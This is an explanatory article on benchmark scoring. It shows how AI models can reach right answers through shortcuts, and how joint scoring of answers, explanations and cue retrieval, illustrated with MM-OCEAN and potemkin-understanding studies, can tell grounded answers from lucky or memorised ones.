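# Right answers for the wrong reasons: splitting benchmark success into separately scored sub-skills

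## What a single right-or-wrong score leaves out

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's final answer matches the key. Accuracy is easy to calculate and compare across systems, but a correct guess counts as much as an answer the system worked out from the evidence. Some evaluators therefore score several things on each item, such as the answer, the reasoning given for it and whether the system can point to the relevant evidence, and then count how often these succeed and fail together.

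One item in a biology benchmark gives an AI agent (here, a language model that can write and run code) a file recording gene activity in individual cells from human hamstring tendon. The agent must pick which of four genes identified the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted PECAM1 from the file and put the same question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model wrote that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list", but it still received full marks for answering PECAM1, which it chose as "the only option left".

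PECAM1 is a biologically sound answer. But the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, so a well-read student could pick it without opening the file. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent can analyse data. The gene's fame is a *shortcut*, a regularity that lets an agent answer correctly on the benchmark without the skill being tested.

Scoring only the final answer is not enough to detect shortcuts. A *component score* is a score for one sub-skill on an item, recorded separately from the final-answer score. For long multiplication, Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues checked the single-digit products, the carrying and the summation separately. They found that a model's final answer could be right while the steps leading to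 it were completely wrong. For questions about a video, an image or a data file, the sub-skill of most interest is usually *cue retrieval*, which means finding or identifying the relevant cues when asked about them. A *cue* is a specific piece of evidence in the input that bears on the answer, such as a gesture at a given second.

### Counting successes together

When each item gets two or more pass-or-fail marks, each possible combination of passes and failures is a *joint cell*. Two marks give four cells, and three give eight. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a personality benchmark with three marks, for a model's rating, its reasoning for the rating and its retrieval of cues, to tell a model that "gets it right" from one that "guesses right". The *marginal rate* of a component is the share of all items that pass on it, whatever their other marks. A *conditional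 rate* is the share of items that pass or fail on one component, counting only those that passed, or only those that failed, on another.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 items correctly, and each finds the cue on 50. Their marginal rates are identical, and a leaderboard with one column for accuracy and one for cues would show a tie. The joint cells could still look like this:

| | Model A, cue found | Model A, cue missed | Model B, cue found | Model B, cue missed |
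|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 45 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Answer wrong | 5 | 35 | 20 | 20 |

A misses the cue in a quarter of its right answers (15 of 60), and B misses it in half (30 of 60). A is right on 90% of the items where it finds the cue and on 30% of those where it misses it. B is right on 60% of items whether or not it finds the cue.

B's 30 is exactly the *independence baseline*, the size a joint cell would have if success on one component were unrelated to success on the other: 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. B is right equally often whether or not it finds the cue. A's 45 is well above the baseline, as one would expect if A's answers depend on the cue. This isn't proof, because the excess could also arise if some videos are clearer than others and A tends to do better on both components on the clear ones.

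How models compare on ungrounded right answers depends on whether those answers are counted as a share of all episodes or of right answers. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents working with data can locate a root cause. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 68.8% of episodes and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 19.5%. Answers that the benchmark classes as right but ungrounded make up about 10% of all episodes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which makes the stronger model look worse. As a share of right answers, the figures are nearly the same, at 14.8% and 16.0%. A model that gives more right answers has more that could be ungrounded. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for both of these shares start at zero and reach above 20%, so the results can't be used to rank the seven models tested, whose shares range from 14.8% to 23.1%.

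Scoring correctness and support together also identifies answers that are supported by their sources but still wrong, for example because they omit part of what the question asked for. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares memory systems for language-model agents, using another language model to check whether the source material supports every checkable claim in an answer. SimpleMem passed this check on 82.3% of answers and QEMem on 77.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shares of answers that were both correct and fully supported were nearly equal, at 73.6% for SimpleMem and 73.2% for QEMem. So about 11% of SimpleMem's supported answers were not correct, compared with about 6% of QEMem's.

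### Three meanings of "grounded"

So far, "grounded" has meant whatever each benchmark checks, but the word covers at least three properties. *Evidence availability* means that the input contains enough to justify the answer. *Evidence recovery* means that the model can state or locate the evidence when asked. *Evidence use* means that the answer depends on the evidence, so changing the evidence changes the answer.

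Availability can fail even when the answer is right and the model is able to use evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B small tables of candidates, each missing one deciding field. The instructions said that a missing field meant unknown, not false, and the model could fill the gap with a single tool call. In 64 such cases, it committed to a candidate 21 times without making the call. Eleven of those answers were right by accident and ten were wrong. Bronder had built two hidden versions of every table, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong, so the near-even split is little evidence about the model. When an automatic rule fetched the missing field, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept all eleven right ones, which shows that it had answered too early. The tasks were artificial and used one fixed setup, and in a later experiment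 a Gemma 4 model made the call in all 512 of its first responses.

The same failure occurs when evidence arrives in stages. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and in some conditions delivers the evidence in layers over several turns. Accuracy in those conditions was 40.1%, but fell to 28.7% when answers that a model had already given before the supporting layer arrived were removed. Nearly three in ten right answers therefore came before the input contained anything to support them.

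On the tendon item, the evidence was available and Opus 5.5 recovered it but did not use it. In the unedited file, PECAM1 stands out in endothelial cells more than any other option, and Zhang and Li describe Opus 5.5's analysis of that file as the work of a careful analyst. They then swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made the data point to PAX7, but Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three runs. A human biologist might defensibly keep the answer out of distrust for data that contradict established knowledge, but across the study, most runs that kept the old answer after such a reversal never mentioned a conflict. On 18 questions of this type, the Claude models were right 95% of the time, but they gave a right answer that also responded to both the deletion and the reversal of the evidence only 41% of the time.

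Older image classifiers that output only a category normally show use without recovery, meaning that they use evidence they cannot report. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which a standard network labels "elephant", to show how heavily such networks rely on texture. Texture is real evidence about what an object is, and the network's answer here plainly depends on it.

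### Explanations that do not report the cause

None of these properties is the same as a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually produced the answer. An explanation can cite evidence that is present and correct and still be a justification added afterwards, or it can cite evidence that never existed. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. On one question about an electrocardiogram, GPT-5-mini still described a slow heartbeat with the atria beating faster than the ventricles, diagnosed complete heart block and chose the correct answer. The clinical description in the question had probably been enough, but the explanation cited the missing image. With the blanks, GPT-5-mini's accuracy over the 60 questions fell only from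 88.0% to 79.5%. GPT-4o's fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it declined to answer, and accuracy counts that as failure even though it is the better response to a blank image.

The pattern does not depend on blank images, which are an extreme test. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Zafar, Murali and Vashist tested whether medical answers that came with a claim about what the image showed changed when the image did. For one model tuned by reinforcement learning, 60.9% of these answers stayed the same whatever the image contained.

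The reverse combination is also possible. Opus 5.5 gave a candid account of an ungrounded choice when it called PECAM1 "the only option left". But that account may be incomplete. A model that had merely ruled out the other three genes should have switched to PAX7 once the data favoured PAX7. Opus 5.5 did not switch, which fits recall of a famous marker better than elimination. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript of the first run.

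Some papers use "faithful" differently, to mean reasoning that stays true to the supplied text. *GRACE* (2026) marks each step of a model's reasoning for this kind of faithfulness and finds that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still end in the right answer. Not all of these right answers are due to luck. In some traces, the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key. In others, it made an error, partly recognised it and corrected course, and the last step was sound. A count of right answers with a flawed step does not distinguish these cases.

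### History: shortcut learning and the Winograd schemas

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped several failures of neural networks under the name *shortcut learning*. One network recognised cows well until they were not on grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the film, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The paper also describes laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls but were actually smelling the paint. In each case, good performance on a test was mistaken for the underlying ability. The usual safeguard, testing on examples held back from training, does not help, because held-back examples from the same source contain the same regularities. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network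 to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance once the shapes moved. Larger datasets do not reliably remove the problem either, because the regularities are often natural, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

A year later, *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense proposed in 2011. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". Each sentence has a twin in which one changed word ("small" for "large") reverses the answer. The researchers cut the sentences until they made no sense, either by deleting both nouns or by keeping only the fragment with the pronoun ("because it is too large").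 The language model RoBERTa-large scored 89.7% on the intact sentences and still scored 60.7% and 64.9% on the cut ones, where guessing gives 50%. It may have beaten chance partly through word associations (roofs get repaired more often than trees do, in Ananya's example) and partly through memory, since the trophy sentence appears widely on the web. On cut sentences from Winogrande, a later set filtered to remove such giveaways, the same model scored about 53%. *Back to Square One* also proposed giving credit only when a model gets both twins right, an early case of counting successes jointly. A model that ignores the changed word gets one twin right and one wrong, so it scores 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs. Under this rule, RoBERTa-large's score on the intact sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

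### Why stronger models did not end the problem

RoBERTa is long obsolete, but newer models can still use shortcuts, because these lie partly in the test items and a more capable model has more stored knowledge to exploit them with. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of shortcuts, because it includes answers that blind guessing would get right, and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On the held-out test it beat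 every leading image-reading model and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Zhang and Li's newer agents, which can open a data file and run their own statistics on it, depend on prior knowledge in much the same way. The Claude models answered 83% of the single-cell questions correctly without a data file.

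## Separate questions for rating, reasoning and cue retrieval

A benchmark can score sub-skills separately by asking a model several questions about the same item. Kang and colleagues do this in MM-OCEAN, a personality benchmark of 1,104 fifteen-second video clips, each showing one person speaking English to the camera. For every clip, a model has to rate the speaker's personality, explain the ratings, and answer multiple-choice questions about what the speaker does and when.

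The ratings cover the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each trait has five levels, from very low to very high. The clips and their correct levels come from ChaLearn First Impressions V2, an older dataset in which crowd workers recorded their impressions of the speakers. A rating is therefore correct if it matches strangers' impressions of the speaker, which may differ from the speaker's actual personality.

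For the explanation, the model lists timestamped observations and cites at least one of them in its rationale for each trait. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric, grades the explanation from 1 to 10 on four criteria: how much of the evidence it covers, whether its reasoning is coherent, whether the cited cues appear in the clip, and whether those cues support the claimed trait level.

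The 5,320 multiple-choice questions test cue retrieval. Each has six options, so blind guessing scores 16.7%. The table shows percentage accuracy in each of the seven categories for all 27 models that Kang and colleagues tested, for the three leading proprietary models, and for the three leading open models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Category | What the model must do | All 27 | Proprietary | Open |
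|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-causal | Choose the chain that links the speaker's actions | 64.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| Mixed emotion | Name the blend of feelings in a given interval | 54.8 | 78.3 | 69.0 |
| Counterfactual | Say which rating would change if a behaviour were absent | 53.6 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Personality attribution | Match the behaviour in a given interval to a trait | 41.7 | 67.3 | 57.5 |
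| Temporal-spatial | Find when and where in the frame a gesture occurs | 37.4 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| Micro-expression | Find when a brief change in the face occurs | 34.6 | 60.3 | 38.5 |
| Spatial | Name the action in a given region of the frame | 30.7 | 54.0 | 34.5 |

The temporal-spatial, micro-expression and spatial questions are the hardest, and they test cue retrieval most directly because the model has to match an event to a time or a place. The open models trail by about 20 points on these questions, compared with 6 to 11 points on the more interpretive categories. Some of the difficulty may come from the input, because Kang and colleagues gave the models frames taken at even intervals. A change of expression that lasts about a second can appear in very few of these frames or in none, so a wrong answer may reflect missing evidence rather than poor retrieval.

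In one micro-expression question, the model must pick which of six 1.2-second intervals contains the facial change most relevant to the speaker's high rating for agreeableness. The right answer is 11.8 to 13.0 seconds, when his eyes widen and his brows rise. Another question on the same clip asks which trait his behaviour between 11.6 and 14.8 seconds supports, and the right answer is high agreeableness. A model that saw both questions could work out the trait from the first and the interval from the second without watching the clip.

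### Building the cue questions

Language models did most of the drafting, and people checked it. A model in the role of "Observer" first listed small events in each clip, such as a raised eyebrow or a short pause. It was told to record only what it could see or hear, without interpretation. Twenty-four trained annotators reviewed 45,609 of these drafts. They accepted 78.2%, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9% because the event did not occur in the clip. When two annotators checked the same clip, they agreed 77% of the time.

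A "Psychologist" model then wrote an argument for each of the crowd's trait levels, citing the checked events as evidence. An "Examiner" model turned these arguments and events into seven questions per clip, and an "Aligner" model checked them for impossible times or coordinates and for contradictions. Finally, human experts reviewed the questions against the video, correcting an option in about 7% of them and dropping about 1.5%.

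The Psychologist, a language model, was given the right level before it looked for reasons. The cues in the answer key are therefore its after-the-fact reasons for a crowd's impression, and the crowd may have reacted to something else, such as the speaker's clothes or voice. A model that responded to the same things as the crowd could rate the speaker correctly and still fail the cue questions.

Before the expert review, Kang and colleagues gave each question and its options, without the video, to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, and dropped the question if both models answered correctly. On average, 4.8 of the seven questions per clip remained. This filter doesn't ensure that every remaining question needs the video, although Kang and colleagues write that it does. A question stays in if only one model can answer it from the text, and a stronger model may find giveaways that both missed. If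 the filter checked one question at a time, as the description suggests, it also could not catch pairs like the two on agreeableness.

The filter probably also lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, one of the 27 models tested. Kang and colleagues had already removed many of the questions that it could answer without the video, so the remaining questions were unusually hard for it. Its accuracy on the cue questions is 17.5%, almost exactly chance.

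### Three marks and eight cells

Each clip gets a pass or fail on each component:

- The rating passes if (traits placed at exactly the right level ÷ 5) ≥ 0.5, which takes three traits out of five.
- The explanation passes if (the judge's mean score ÷ 10) ≥ 0.7.
- Cue retrieval passes if (questions answered correctly ÷ questions kept for that clip) ≥ 0.5.

Each mark applies to a whole clip. The benchmark's headline figures count a clip as a "correct rating" when at least three trait levels match, and the cue questions that the model failed may concern other traits. The cue mark is also easier to get on some clips because the number of surviving questions varies. A model needs two right answers out of four questions but three out of five, so one that guesses blindly would pass about 13% of the time with four questions and less than 4% of the time with five.

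Kang and colleagues do not report the eight joint cells one by one. They report four rates built from them:

- prejudice rate = P(cues fail, given that the rating passes)
- confabulation rate = P(explanation fails, given that the rating passes)
- integration-failure rate = P(rating fails, given that cues pass)
- holistic-grounding rate = P(rating, explanation and cues all pass)

| Rating | Explanation | Cues | Counts towards |
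|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | holistic grounding |
| pass | pass | fail | prejudice |
| pass | fail | pass | confabulation |
| pass | fail | fail | prejudice and confabulation |
| fail | pass | pass | integration failure |
| fail | fail | pass | integration failure |
| fail | pass | fail | none |
| fail | fail | fail | none |

Only holistic grounding corresponds to a single cell, and it is measured as a share of all clips. Prejudice, confabulation and integration failure are conditional rates that each cover two cells. Adding the prejudice and confabulation rates doesn't give a total for right ratings with a poor explanation or wrong cues, because a clip with both flaws counts towards both rates.

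Kang and colleagues also define confabulation in two ways. In their introduction, it means a plausible rationale with the wrong cues. In the formula, which the published figures follow, it means a right rating with a failed explanation, whether or not the cues are right. A clip with a right rating, a persuasive explanation and wrong cues is therefore confabulation by the introduction's definition but only prejudice by the formula's. The introduction's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, because under the formula an explanation can fail without inventing anything. The judge gives its lowest marks for coverage of the evidence (5.1 out of 10 on average), so an honest explanation that leaves out too many cues can count as confabulation.

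### Results for 27 models

Across the 27 models, the prejudice rate averages 51.3% and the holistic-grounding rate averages 10.4%. Gemini 3 Flash has the best holistic-grounding rate, at 33.5%, and two small open models score zero. The table shows selected results in per cent.

| Model | Ratings right | Cue questions right | Prejudice | Confabulation | Integration failure | Holistic grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
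| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 66.5 | 17.2 | 44.7 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 46.4 | 36.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 53.2 | 33.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 56.5 | 28.0 | 43.9 | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 48.1 | 41.5 | 54.3 | 40.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9 | 36.6 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 37.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 38.3 | 4.5 |

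Kang and colleagues summarise the prejudice result by saying that 51% of correct ratings lacked grounded cues. The figure is actually an unweighted average of 27 models' rates (51.3%). Pooling the correct ratings would give more weight to the better raters. The average also depends heavily on which models are included. It is about 40% for the 13 proprietary models, about 62% for the 14 open ones, and 14.5% for the three models with the best holistic rates.

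The rate has fallen fast in newer models, from 69.7% in GPT-4o to 15.5% in GPT-5.5, while accuracy on the ratings rose by less than three points. A leaderboard with only the ratings would have shown almost none of this improvement. Open models also trail proprietary ones mainly on cues. On each task, the best three open models trail the best three proprietary models by 3.3 points on ratings (55.8% against 59.1%), by 0.24 on the judge's ten-point scale and by 18 points on cue questions (49.8% against 67.8%). The main text gives the last gap as 26.6%, which is the 18 points as a percentage of the proprietary score.

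The holistic rates are low largely because of the pass mark for explanations. The judge gives even the best models an average of only 6.65, below the 7 needed to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro does best on cue questions, but its explanations fail for more than half of the ratings it gets right. When Kang and colleagues raised the pass mark to 8, the best holistic rate fell to about 4.7%. The order of the models is more stable. Across 27 combinations of thresholds, the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.92, though some combinations are duplicates because rating thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 both require three traits out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves, and a figure such as 33.5% means little without its thresholds.

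### How much a right rating shows

In the answer key, 47.5% of the trait levels are "medium". A program that answered "medium" for every trait of every speaker would get 47.5% of the ratings right without watching anything. The leaderboard lists only the 20% random-guessing baseline, which makes the models look much better than they are. The models average just under 50%, and eight of the 27 score below 47.5%. If the five traits were unrelated, the "medium" program would also pass the rating mark on about 45% of clips.

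This makes the high prejudice rates less surprising. A model can get many ratings right without evidence, so there is no reason to expect that it found the right cues. At least one model, MiMo-VL-7B, seems to rate in roughly this way. It answers "medium" 70.9% of the time and gets 51.1% of its ratings right, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. If anything, this strengthens Kang and colleagues' case against scoring the ratings alone. But it also means that the prejudice rate measures weaknesses in the rating task as well as in the models.

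Kang and colleagues also sort models into profiles by comparing their ranks on the three tasks. They average a model's ranks on explanations and cue questions, then subtract its rank on ratings. A result of +5 or more makes it a "confident rater", and −5 or less a "cautious reasoner". Llama 4 Maverick ranks 4th on ratings but 17th and 19th on the other two tasks, so it scores +14. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks 25th on ratings and scores −16.5. In the text, Kang and colleagues count five models of each kind, but by the leaderboard's figures six models meet the first cut-off and seven meet the second.

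Gemini 2.5 Flash rates 48.9% of traits "high", compared with the crowd's 30.4%, and uses "medium" much less often than the crowd, so "cautious" describes it poorly. Nearly four in five of its wrong ratings are off by a single level. Its integration-failure rate of 59% may therefore come more from generous rating than from an inability to combine cues into a judgement. The profiles are also based on separate rankings for each task, so they can't show whether a model succeeds on the same clips across tasks.

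### A worked comparison, option letters and the missing human score

Kang and colleagues illustrate prejudice with a clip of a young man talking about video-editing software. The crowd, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash all rate him low on extraversion. The two models give similar explanations, which the judge scores 7.8 for GPT-4o and 8.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o cites a calm, measured tone and little outward energy, and Gemini 3 Flash cites a low-energy voice and averted gaze. On a cue question about which trait his behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds most directly supports, Gemini 3 Flash picks the keyed answer, low extraversion, while GPT-4o picks high conscientiousness because of his careful thought.

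Kang and colleagues conclude from this that only Gemini 3 Flash can locate the behaviour behind the rating, but the question already gives the interval. According to the checked annotation, the man's gaze drifts down and to the left during that interval while he keeps talking with a neutral face. A viewer could see this and still take it for careful thought, so GPT-4o may have missed the cue, or it may have seen it and interpreted it differently from the answer key. A missed cue is plausible, because Kang and colleagues report that the two models also diverged on the clip's other six questions, some of which ask about times and places. But even a clear miss would only be a failure to recover evidence, and GPT-4o's rating might still depend on the man's gaze.

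Some weaker models fail the cue questions because they favour certain option letters, which has little to do with the cues. Kang and colleagues measure this bias as the standard deviation, in percentage points, of how often a model picks each of the six letters. A model that used all six equally would score 0, and one that always gave the same letter would score about 37. GPT-5.5 scores 0.7 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 scores 19.5. Across the 27 models, the correlation between this bias and accuracy on the cue questions is about −0.68, and every model with a bias above 10 is in the bottom third for accuracy. A model may favour certain letters because it can't find the cue or because it handles lettered options badly, and the bias score doesn't distinguish the two. For models with a strong letter bias, a high prejudice rate is therefore weak evidence about what they detect in the video.

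A human score would help to distinguish model failures from faulty questions, but Kang and colleagues report none for any of the three tasks. They call 153 questions that no model answered correctly "human-only", without testing whether people can answer them. Some of the questions may have wrong answer keys. The breakdown that contains these 153 adds up to 8,475 questions, so it can't describe the released set of 5,320.

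### Correct definitions, failed applications

MM-OCEAN tests whether a model that answers correctly can also find the evidence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can apply knowledge that it can state. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about them. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would be unlikely to make it.

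The paper's name for this comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Its formal argument is about why exams work for people. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an understanding of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0), and write f* for the correct function. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a *keystone*. Any human f that agrees with f* on the keystone is f*. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. Passing the keystone then doesn't show that the model understands the concept, because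 the model can misunderstand it in ways that people don't.

To measure this, they took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The models had to define each concept, judge whether examples fit it, generate an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate", the failure rate among concepts that the model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

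The 0.55 is easy to misread because it is twice the error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to make 1 mean chance. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling only makes the results harder to interpret. It also disputes the premise that people who can define a concept can use it, since plenty of people have memorised definitions they can't apply. This second objection is more serious because the argument depends on that premise. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with selected examples of errors that a person would not make, but give no human score on the tasks. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Performance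 on further questions improved only modestly, so the result does not depend on definitions being an unusually weak test.

Because 94.2% of definitions are correct, conditioning on a correct definition also removes only about 13 of the 224 combinations of model and concept, so the potemkin rate is close to an ordinary error rate. The study shows that correct definitions and failed applications often occur together, but it has too few wrong definitions to show whether a correct one makes successful application more likely.

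Some of the failures may come from the tasks. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory generation task but only 17% of the literary ones. Many of the game-theory tasks added constraints, such as a table of payoffs in which no number appears twice, and a model can break these and still understand the concept. Grading may account for other failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* presents the individual items with the models' answers. One item requires a model to turn a story about two people dressing for a date into a symmetric game, one in which swapping the players changes nothing. Gemini 2.0's answer opens by giving both players +2 if they dress up, +5 if they dress down and −10 if they differ. These payoffs are symmetric, but the answer counts as incorrect.

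A second test in the study needs no answer key. Each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged, in a separate query, whether its own text was an instance. With the doubling undone, the judgment contradicted what the model had set out to generate in about 11% of cases overall, in 32% for GPT-4o and in under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. A consistent but mistaken idea of the concept can't explain these contradictions, because it would lead to matching answers in both queries.

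The gap between stating and applying varies widely between tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures it for reasoning about what other people know and believe. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to predict or judge their behaviour. Across the models tested on SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 points. On OpenToM it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on DynToM a Qwen model was 7.3 points better at reasoning about how mental states change than at identifying them.

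## What the joint cells add to the separate scores

The potemkin rate is close to an ordinary error rate because nearly all the definitions were correct. MM-OCEAN's prejudice rate, the share of clips with a passing rating that fail on cues, could be redundant for a different reason. If a model's success on ratings is independent of its success on cues, clips with a passing rating fail on cues as often as clips in general, so the prejudice rate equals the model's overall failure rate on cues. A high rate would then show that the model does badly on cue questions, but not how it arrives at its ratings.

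### The baseline and its limits

Let *a* be the share of items that pass on one component and *b* the share that pass on another. If the two are unrelated, the cell for items that pass on both has size *a* × *b*, and the items that pass on the first but fail on the second make up *a* − *ab*. Dividing by *a* gives the conditional rate:

P(second fails, given that the first passes) = (a − ab) ÷ a = 1 − b

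The first component is no longer included. Finding out whether the components are related requires a comparison, such as with the failure rate on cues among clips whose rating fails.

When the components are related, the marginal rates still limit the joint cell. It can't be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. It also can't be smaller than *a* + *b* − 1, because the items that pass on at least one component amount to *a* + *b* minus the joint cell, and that can't exceed 1. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

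max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share that pass on both ≤ min(a, b)

Models A and B in the earlier example each answered 60% of items correctly and found the cue on 50%. Their joint cell could have been anywhere from 10% to 50%, so we learned a lot by counting it. The possible range is much narrower when the marginal rates are high. If two components each pass on 95% of items, the joint cell must lie between 90% and 95%.

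Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure that corrects for the baseline in a 2020 paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (not the medical study of the same name). They used it to compare two image classifiers, but the formula works equally well for two components of one model. It takes the share of items on which both succeed or both fail, and asks how far this exceeds what unrelated components would give:

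error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A's components agree on 80% of items and B's on 50%. Expected agreement is 50% for both, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0. Agreement cannot exceed 1 − |a − b|, so A can score at most 0.8. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that earlier work applied the measure to classifiers with very different accuracies, which forces it to be low however their errors are related.

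### A test on MM-OCEAN's published figures

Kang and colleagues publish everything needed for such a comparison except the share of clips on which a model's rating passes, because they report accuracy per trait rather than per clip. The estimates below are new calculations from their leaderboard, not results they report.

Suppose that a model rates each trait correctly with probability *p*, and that its five ratings on a clip are right or wrong independently of one another. The share of clips with at least three right is then

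10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

GPT-4o's accuracy of 53.3% gives 56%. Its integration-failure rate is 38.3%, so the rating passes on 61.7% of the clips where the cues pass. If right ratings depended on finding the cues, that share should be well above 56%.

| Model | Rating passes, all clips (estimate) | Rating passes, clips where cues pass | All three pass (expected) | All three pass (reported) |
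|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 71% | 34.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 64% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61% | 61% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 62% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

The gap is small for every model, and for Gemini 3 Flash it is reversed. The estimated error consistency between ratings and cues is 0.09 for GPT-5.5 (highest possible value 0.53), 0.06 for GPT-4o (0.46) and 0.01 for Gemma (0.80).

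The "expected" column is the estimated pass rate for ratings multiplied by the two published conditional pass rates. For GPT-4o this is 0.562 × 0.303 × 0.243 = 4.1%. This assumes that, among clips with a passing rating, the explanation and the cues pass independently. All four results are within one percentage point of the reported holistic-grounding rates, so for these models the three-way cell adds almost no information beyond the conditional rates.

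The conditional rates add little to the plain scores for ranking models. Ordering the 27 models by prejudice rate gives almost the same list as ordering them by accuracy on the cue questions, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Integration failure follows accuracy on ratings nearly as closely, at 0.97. This pattern would appear if the components were unrelated, but also if they were related to about the same degree in every model, so the rankings alone don't prove independence.

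If the marks are nearly unrelated, the models may be rating speakers without using the cues. That is Kang and colleagues' thesis, and near-independence would support it better than a high prejudice rate does. But the cue questions may instead test a skill that has little to do with rating people, such as reading coordinates. In either case, a low prejudice rate would not show that the ratings are grounded in the cues. GPT-5.5's rate of 15.5% would mean only that it passes the cue test on about 85% of clips, whether or not it rates the speaker correctly.

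### How far the estimate depends on its assumption

Part of the assumption does not affect GPT-4o's estimate. The five traits differ in difficulty, with average accuracy ranging from 37.7% for neuroticism to 54.5% for extraversion. Varying GPT-4o's accuracies across the traits in the same way still gives an estimate of 56%.

Independence between the traits is much more doubtful, as the figures for Gemini 3 Flash show. Its prejudice and integration-failure rates both involve the cell for clips that pass on both ratings and cues, so together they fix the ratio between the two pass rates. If Gemini 3 Flash passed on ratings in 75% of clips, it would have to pass on cues in 87% and on both in 62%. There would then be no clip on which it failed both, since 75 + 87 − 62 = 100. The published rates therefore allow a ratings pass rate of at most 75%, and the true rate is probably lower, because it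 is hardly credible that the model never failed both.

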